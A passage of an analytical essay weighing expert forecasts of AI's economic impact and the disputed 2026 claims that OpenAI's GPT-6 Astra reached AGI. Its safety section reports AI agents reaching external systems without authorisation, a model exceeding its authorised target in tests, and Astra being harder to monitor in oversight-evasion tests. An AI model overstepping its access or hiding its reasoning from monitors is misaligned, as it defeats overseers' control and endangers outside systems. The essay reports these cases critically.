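The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth looks less cautious beside other long-range forecasts. Karger and colleagues found two for the late 2040s, which predict growth of 1.3 and 1.6 percent, partly because the population is ageing. If those are a fair estimate of growth without a large AI effect, the economists' forecast implies that AI will add about a percentage point to annual growth, far more than Acemoglu calculated for the decade he studied.

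In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the US economy to be worth $54.7 trillion by 2050, 25 percent more than in their overall forecast. But they expected median household income to be only 7 percent higher, at $100,000 rather than about $93,000. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth, up from 71 percent in 2023 and the highest share since 1939.

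The participation rate was 62.6 percent in January 2025, so a fall to 55 percent would be large. Karger and colleagues attributed about 10 million "lost jobs" to AI by comparing the economists' forecasts for 2050 in the slow and rapid scenarios, which differ by 4.2 percentage points of the adult population. These would be people neither working nor looking for work. The forecast doesn't distinguish anyone who gave up after losing a job to AI from anyone who retired early because they could afford to.

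One survey question, about how Americans will rate their lives, bears directly on whether AI will "elevate humanity". Americans gave their lives an average rating of 6.7 in 2024, on a scale from 0 to 10. The median economist expected 6.7 in 2050 overall and 6.5 in the rapid scenario. Economists thus thought very capable AI would make the country richer but its people, if anything, slightly less satisfied. The superforecasters expected 7.0 whatever happened with AI.

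### Why the economists expected so little

In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Many also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that several doubted a developed country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had.

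Their forecasts of AI use imply slow adoption. People used generative AI in about 3 percent of work hours in 2024, by one estimate. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected that share to reach 24 percent in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. People would still work more than a third of their hours without AI, 20 years after it had surpassed them at most tasks. The measure leaves out work that AI does alone, so it may understate AI's part in the economy. Some of the remaining hours might also be in jobs where customers want a person. Even so, anyone who thinks firms would hire AI workers as soon as they became available should expect much higher figures.

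Respondents were also much less certain than the medians suggest. Under rapid progress, the typical economist gave an 80 percent chance that annual growth in 2045–49 would be between 1 and 7 percent. The lower end allowed for war, social unrest and mass withdrawal from work. AI experts considered very fast growth more likely. Karger and colleagues pooled the AI experts' answers for the rapid scenario and found at least a 10 percent chance of growth of 10 percent a year or more. The participants who forecast the fastest growth by 2030 mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs, as Amodei does.

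### Published forecasts differ much more

Published growth forecasts from economists and AI companies range far more widely than the survey medians. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham collected 14 estimates from 2023 to 2025. The lowest was Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year, and the highest was 30. Cunningham has also compared economists with AI insiders. Most of the economists expected AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 points a year to growth, while most of the insiders expected 3 to 30. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, was an exception among the insiders.

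Economists' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because many of them reused the same inputs. An IMF estimate for Europe used almost exactly Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and savings. Economists at the European Central Bank also used his method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model used his 23 percent for the share of exposed work that firms could profitably automate. If that figure is too low for language models, as it may well be, all these estimates are too low.

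Some of the high figures are equally misleading about what people believe. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh calculated growth of about 18 percent a year for a scenario in which AI can do all work within 20 years. The highest figure comes from GATE, the Epoch AI model whose results depend heavily on bottlenecks. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, wrote that he did not expect growth in the United States to average 30 percent over the next ten years. He expected such growth to take longer and did not fully trust the model.

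The estimates also measure different things. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applies many of them to US GDP through 2035 for comparison, but notes that Epoch AI modelled the whole world and McKinsey modelled productivity in 47 countries. Cunningham's range therefore combines answers to related but different questions, so readers can't infer from it how far apart the forecasters would be on the same question.

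### Capabilities or their effects

Cunningham concluded that the dispute was "about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters mostly disagreed about how capable AI will become and would make similar economic forecasts if they agreed on that. Karger and colleagues could test this because they had asked everyone to forecast the economy under the same scenarios.

They split the variance of the economists' forecasts (a standard measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread) into four parts, which were as follows for GDP growth in 2025–29.

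| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about effects explained about 50 times as much of the spread in forecasts as disagreement about capabilities did. The pattern was similar for 2050 and for participation, unemployment, income and wealth. Each economist's own uncertainty was usually larger than either kind of disagreement, so most of them would not be very surprised if a colleague's forecast turned out to be right.

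The economists disagreed a good deal about AI capabilities, so the 0.3 percent does not mean they agreed about AI. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent. This disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts because they thought capabilities had little effect on growth.

Suppose one person gives rapid AI progress a 10 percent chance and another gives it a 50 percent chance, and both expect growth of 3 percent if it happens and 2 percent otherwise. Their overall growth forecasts are 2.1 and 2.5 percent. If both expected 15 percent growth with rapid progress, their forecasts would be 3.3 and 8.5 percent. Disagreement about AI capabilities could therefore affect growth forecasts much more among people who expect rapid progress to cause explosive growth than among these economists.

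The method has weaknesses too. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so some disagreement about capabilities counts as disagreement about effects. This probably matters little, because moving 43 percentage points of probability from slow to moderate would raise the growth forecast by only about 0.3 points, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts spans a full point. The researchers also discarded between 11 and 21 percent of the economists' answers on each question because the stated probabilities were inconsistent. A more serious problem is that two people could imagine very different machines under "rapid" progress. One might assume AI that barely meets the description, and the other a superintelligence.

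The survey is still strong evidence against a simple version of Cunningham's explanation. In the rapid scenario, economists were told to assume that AI surpassed people at most mental and physical work, and they forecast growth of 3.5 percent. Korinek and Suh assumed full automation and calculated 18 percent. Full automation goes further than the rapid scenario, but that difference explains the whole gap only if the last few human tasks are severe bottlenecks, and whether they are is a question about economics.

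### Why AI staff sounded more moderate than their leaders

In the rapid scenario, the AI experts forecast growth of 5.3 percent for 2045–49, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Amodei has predicted. Their overall forecast was 3 percent. The survey's design may be one reason these forecasts are lower than Amodei's. Participants saw charts of past growth beside each question, and Karger and colleagues suspect that some kept their answers too close to the historical figures. The rapid scenario also did not describe the most extreme possibilities, such as AI that keeps redesigning itself.

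The results also depend on who the AI experts were. Of the 52, 25 worked on policy at think tanks and similar institutions, and 27 were researchers and engineers at companies, including the leading laboratories and well-funded start-ups. People who train models may know a lot about next year's models without having thought much about economic growth in 2045. The survey took eight hours and asked about 2050, so the people most convinced that AI was about to transform the world may have been the least willing to take part.

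Prominent insiders are also an unusual sample because a forecast of 15 percent growth attracts more attention than one of 3 percent, so an engineer who expects moderate growth is unlikely to become well known for saying so. Executives have better information about unreleased systems than most of their employees, and they have a financial interest in high expectations. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that working in AI doesn't by itself lead people to expect explosive growth.

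### The *Financial Times* survey

In October 2026 the *Financial Times* published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA* reported that 54 percent expected AI to bring large economic benefits and significant productivity gains to many or nearly all G20 countries over the next decade. The economists argued that countries could gain by adopting AI without developing it, as they had with electricity and computers. Exame's *IA pode impulsionar economias do G20 além de EUA e China* (2026) reported that most did not expect a large or lasting rise in unemployment, although 32 warned that weak infrastructure could leave African countries behind.

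These economists answered a different question from those in the Karger survey, which may be why they sound more optimistic. The 54 percent figure concerns how many countries will benefit, so it excludes any economist who expected an enormous boom only in the United States and China. "Significant" could also mean half a percentage point a year. udn's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業* reported that the World Bank expects global productivity to grow by only about 0.8 percent a year this decade, so half a point would be a big change. An economist who expected a change of that size could agree with the majority in both surveys.

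### Two attempts to reach agreement

If experts disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments, discussion should bring them closer. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes two attempts by the Forecasting Research Institute to reduce disagreement this way.

In the first, a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. Participants had incentives to explain their reasoning clearly. They could read the other group's arguments and win rewards for predicting its answers, which required them to understand why its members held their views.

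| Group | Median probability at the start | Median probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 25% | 25% |

The AI experts' estimate was five times the superforecasters' at the start and ten times at the end. Participants had dozens of other questions to answer, so they might not have studied this one closely. The institute therefore brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI for a second project. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on it over two months and had to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still did not converge. This group disagreed about AI in general, so the result is less direct evidence about growth than the tournament, but it makes it unlikely that the two sides disagree simply because they misunderstand each other.

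### Do prior beliefs explain the gap?

The *Asterisk* essay is by a sceptic who debated explosive growth in the magazine in 2023 and found people still making the same arguments three years later. It argues that people mostly keep the beliefs they started with because the arguments on both sides are weak, and that those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. Jones and Tonetti's simulations are weak in this sense. Growth explodes under some assumptions and hardly changes under others, so a reader who already finds one set of assumptions more plausible has little reason to switch.

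The essay concedes that this is partly circular, since an argument that persuades nobody is weak by definition. But the explanation can be tested against the tournament. In Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical account of how to learn from evidence,

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 5 percent is 1 to 19 and 25 percent is 1 to 3. The strength of evidence is how many times as likely the evidence would be if the prediction were true than if it were false. Evidence with a strength of two doubles the odds, which would raise the superforecasters' 5 percent to 9.5 percent and the AI experts' 25 percent to 40 percent. Raising the superforecasters' forecast to 25 percent would take a strength of more than six. This supports the essay's main point, because modest evidence leaves people with different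 starting beliefs far apart even when they agree completely about what it means.

However, different starting beliefs can't explain why the groups' estimates moved further apart. If both groups had judged the same arguments equally strong, their estimates would have moved in the same direction. The superforecasters' estimate fell from 5 to 2.5 percent, which roughly halved the odds. Halving the AI experts' odds would have lowered their estimate from 25 to 14 percent, but it stayed at 25. Unless the superforecasters were mainly following one another, the two groups must have disagreed about how strong the arguments were.

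That disagreement likely stems in part from how the two groups interpret history. A superforecaster might regard centuries without 15 percent growth as strong evidence that it won't happen. An AI expert might give that record little weight, because nobody then had machines that could replace human thought. The written answers in the 2026 survey fit this account. Karger and colleagues found that the economists' reasons depended more on their existing views of economies and institutions than on which AI scenario they were considering. Coey attributes the divide to bottlenecks, but the two explanations are compatible if a belief in bottlenecks is one of the economists' existing views.

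Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found a similar pattern in forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reached very different conclusions. This suggests that the disagreement isn't only between economists and technologists, and that a person's profession is a poor guide to what they believe about history.

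### The experts' record on AI progress

Progress in AI seems to have changed researchers' forecasts more than debate about growth has. Sarma and colleagues report that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier. The forecast for full automation of work moved even further, from 2164 to 2116.

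These revisions are also a reason to distrust the surveys, because experts who keep moving their forecasts to earlier dates have been underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was still underestimating it. The economists in the Karger survey answered before most of that year's advances, including the Navier–Stokes proof, so their 14 percent estimate for rapid progress may already be out of date.

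But correcting this mistake alone would not produce a forecast of explosive growth. In February 2026, the institute surveyed another panel of experts, who gave rapid progress a higher probability than the participants in the Karger survey did but made very similar economic forecasts. For growth to reach Amodei's 10 to 15 percent, economists would have to be wrong about the effects of capable AI as well as its arrival.

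Forecasters who expect slow economic change might be wrong, but their record of predicting AI capabilities is poor evidence either way. Someone can underestimate how quickly AI will learn to write software and still be right about how slowly hospitals will change. AI researchers themselves put full automation of work 69 years after the date when machines could do every task better than people, although Sarma and colleagues warn that the wording of such questions can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

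Few long-range forecasts of this kind can be checked yet, so nobody knows which group makes the best ones. GDP figures in 2030 may not help much, because all four groups in the Karger survey gave nearly the same overall forecast for 2025–29. Growth well above 4 percent would count against all four groups, but growth of 2.5 percent would match the forecasts of both the economists and the AI experts.

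## What followed when OpenAI's leaders said AGI was near or here

The surveyed experts had to imagine an economy with AGI. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI's leaders said that AGI was months away or had already arrived, so those months are an early test of Altman's guess at DealBook that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". The test is imperfect, mainly because people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

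### Altman's forecast and Brockman's announcement

In August 2026, in interviews for *TIME*'s *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), Altman said that before the end of the year OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI, as Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reported. Mark Chen, who leads the company's research, estimated that OpenAI was about 80 percent of the way there, though there is no agreed scale for measuring this.

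Altman based his forecast on Astra, a new generation of models. He expected it to be OpenAI's first to make inventions that mattered, an ability he considered especially close to what he meant by AGI. OpenAI's charter uses a different standard, which concerns paid work.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He expected people to look back and conclude that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he added, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*.

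OpenAI did not formally make the same claim in its launch materials. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that when Brockman was asked whether the company was declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Because his announcement had no effect on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, it is weaker evidence than a formal declaration under the original terms would have been.

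His colleagues were less enthusiastic about the word. Days before the launch, Altman called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Pachocki, the chief scientist, wrote in an essay accompanying the release that AI could only simulate aspects of human behaviour.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, supported Brockman, saying that AGI had arrived. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* noted that Huang had already said so in March. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia processors, so Huang has an interest in the model's reputation. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test that Astra had met.

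### Two scores on the same test

Much of the dispute concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It places an AI system in turn-based games it has never seen, without instructions. The system has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public before releasing them, and people can solve every game.

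ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and OpenAI's software condenses long conversations so that the model can still use earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
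|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because it tests every model under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is arguably a better guide to what Astra can do for a customer because it keeps the model's earlier reasoning available, much as a person solving a puzzle remembers their earlier thoughts. Both scores are correct, but anyone who quotes the 99.9 percent figure needs to name the harness that produced it.

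Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had made this mistake. It also pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's setup than at maximum effort in the neutral one.

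The headline of that article goes too far, however. The same model played in both cases, and a harness that preserves a model's reasoning can help only if the reasoning is useful. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of similar settings on Sol, but tripling 7.8 percent would give only about 23 percent. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the Standard harness, so it was a large advance by either measure.

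Astra also learned efficiently. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. Efficiency matters for the AGI claim because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

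But ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where Astra failed more than a third of the test. Even a perfect score would not be enough, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems people face. Running a small business, for example, involves customers who change their minds and goals that conflict.

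### Why sceptics rejected the claim

To count as AGI under the charter's definition, Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compared the model's results with that standard. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for Sol. Astra scored 59.3 percent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 percent on a test of automating multi-step workflows.

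These results fall well short of what an employer would need to leave Astra unsupervised. If Astra had a 72.6 percent chance of completing each task correctly, and failures were independent, it would get five such tasks a day all right on about one day in five, and someone would have to find the errors on the other days. The results still show progress towards autonomy, since Astra was faster and more accurate than Sol.

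Some of the most impressive evidence from that month, the Navier–Stokes proof, came from an unreleased OpenAI model that the company described as more capable than Astra. Astra then helped to formalise and check the proof. AGI Society argued that abilities spread across several systems do not show that any one of them has general intelligence. This objection would be weaker if a company could combine the systems into one product that chose between them, as GPT-5 did with its models.

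AGI Society also found that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, who formerly advised OpenAI on policy, proposed a test made up of ten very different tasks. They would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. A system that excelled at mathematics and programming could still fail.

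On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, and Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. The computer scientist Yann LeCun asked how that could be true when no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. One reader replied that those teenagers also had 17 years of experience beforehand, and another that robotaxis already carried passengers. Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

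LeCun's argument is strong against definitions like Hassabis's, which include an athlete's physical skill. It is weaker against OpenAI's charter definition, because much valuable work takes place entirely on computers. The unreliable results on office tasks are therefore a better reason to doubt that Astra met OpenAI's definition.

### Ordinary life and the economy

Altman predicted at DealBook that after AGI the world would go on "mostly the same way", although the economy would grow faster. In December 2026 it was too early to check the prediction of faster growth against GDP data. The US government normally publishes its first GDP estimate about a month after a quarter ends, so the newest estimate covered July to September. Astra was available for only the last four weeks of that quarter, and at first only to a limited set of organisations.

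If Astra had immediately made a tenth of all workers 10 percent more productive, output would have been about 1 percent higher for four of the quarter's 13 weeks, or 0.3 percent higher over the whole quarter. Economists could hardly distinguish such an increase from ordinary changes in trade, inventories and public spending. The estimate that US productivity grew by 2.7 percent in 2025 can't be used to measure Astra's effect either, because Astra wasn't in use then.

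Studies of firms and workers are more detailed, but the main ones from 2026 also appeared before the launch. They show how earlier AI systems affected the economy, which is a useful baseline for judging Astra.

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

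But the 37 percent figure could hide real gains. A company that attributed 1 percent of its profit to AI in 2025 and 10 percent in 2026 would count the same in both years. Competition can also pass the benefit on to customers. If every law firm halved the cost of drafting a contract and lowered its prices to match, the firms' profits wouldn't change but their clients would be better off.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied AI's effect on software development, where AI is especially capable. Their results, which MIT's Sloan School of Management described in September, show the effect shrinking from coding to releases to downloads. Developers' coding activity rose by as much as 180 percent and the number of software versions they released rose by 30 percent, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

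If both increases applied to the same developers, 2.8 times as much coding produced 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may have improved the software without adding to the number of releases. But people have limited time to try new programs, and faster coding with AI can't give them more. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI speeds up the middle of a software job and leaves the rest to people.

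It also qualifies Altman's talk of a "new renaissance." In December, Business Standard reported, he noted that developers had not generally used AI to build entire applications at the start of 2026. Start-ups may still spend years finding people who want a product, even if they can now build it in a weekend.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford University have found the clearest sign of harm to workers. They track employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of American workers. In an August 2026 update, they found no widespread displacement, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

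A gap this large matters a great deal to the young workers affected but would barely show in national figures. If they would normally make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall would amount to about 0.4 percent of all employment. The cause is also uncertain, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and AI can help with many of the jobs they cut. Payroll records can show whether employers reduced junior hiring more in occupations exposed to AI, but not why.

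These findings fit Altman's expectation of a mostly familiar world, at least for the AI of early and mid-2026. They fit equally well with the view that AGI had not arrived, and with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that its arrival would change little at first. There is no evidence yet on whether growth then accelerates, as Altman said it would.

### Safety problems before and during the AGI era

Altman also said at DealBook that many of the safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment". In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached external computer systems without authorisation during testing or training. The best-known incident happened in July, before OpenAI released Astra. Serious safety problems therefore came before AGI, whether or not Astra was AGI.

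Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Fried also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI called the decline serious but said the model still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

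OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra behaved better than Sol in a new test. Models faced a difficult or impossible task and could attempt it by going beyond their authorised target. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed this test after the July incident, so it mainly checks for a failure the company already knew about.

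OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August and stopped training and testing its most capable models in September. Late that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that Altman thought safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moved.

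The delay was short, and by early December OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi considered it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using an Anthropic model. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI has complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. That uncertainty gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep its pauses brief.

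Governments responded mainly with talks and promises. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, explained that when OpenAI released Astra, the American review of new models before release was voluntary and Europe had no such check. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence. Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it.

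OpenAI's own pauses show that developers could not leave the serious problems until after AGI, which counts against a broad reading of Altman's safety prediction. The pauses don't refute his literal claim about "many" concerns, because people could find and contain the damage OpenAI's agents did, and the worst concerns, such as people permanently losing control, had not come true.

His Davos prediction, that the world would "freak out for two weeks" over AGI and then return to normal, was less accurate about politicians and executives. The accord came almost four weeks after Brockman's announcement, and Altman and Amodei were still publishing proposals for limits at the end of November. The prediction may have been more accurate about everyone else. But the alarm followed the incidents and the general speed of progress at least as much as the announcement, so it is hard to know how people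 would have reacted to AGI alone.

The "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence also looked shorter. Only 88 days separated Brockman's welcome to the AGI era from his and Altman's call for limits on superintelligence. This suggests that the two men no longer thought of superintelligence as a distant stage, though it doesn't prove that it was close, since a careful company would want rules early.

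### Choosing a starting date

Altman's prediction is about what happens once AGI exists, so testing it requires a date for AGI's arrival. Leading figures in the industry gave very different dates.

| Speaker | Time of statement in 2026 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | March | AGI already achieved |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August | AGI by the end of the year |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September | AGI probably here, perhaps with Astra |
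| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October | AGI within two to three years |
| Elon Musk, xAI | November | Superintelligence already here |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | By early December | 65 percent chance of AGI by 2028 |

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, had previously put the chance at 50 percent, according to Inc. Russia. He raised it after a run of scientific results that included the Riemann proof. Inc. Russia also reports that experiments in physics, chemistry and biology take as long as before, and that researchers now have many more results to check.

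As of December 2026, AGI had existed for about nine months by Huang's date and three months by Brockman's, while by Hassabis's it had not yet arrived. Three months is less time than a large company may need to approve new software, let alone reorganise its staff around it. Earlier in the year, Brockman had said in an interview published by Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI now needed to see how people used its models in real knowledge work to develop them further.

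The loose definition of AGI makes the prediction harder to test, even over a longer period. If 2027 is uneventful, Altman can say AGI arrived and mattered less than people expected, while a critic can say it never arrived. If the economy booms, Altman can attribute the boom to superintelligence, which he always expected to matter more.
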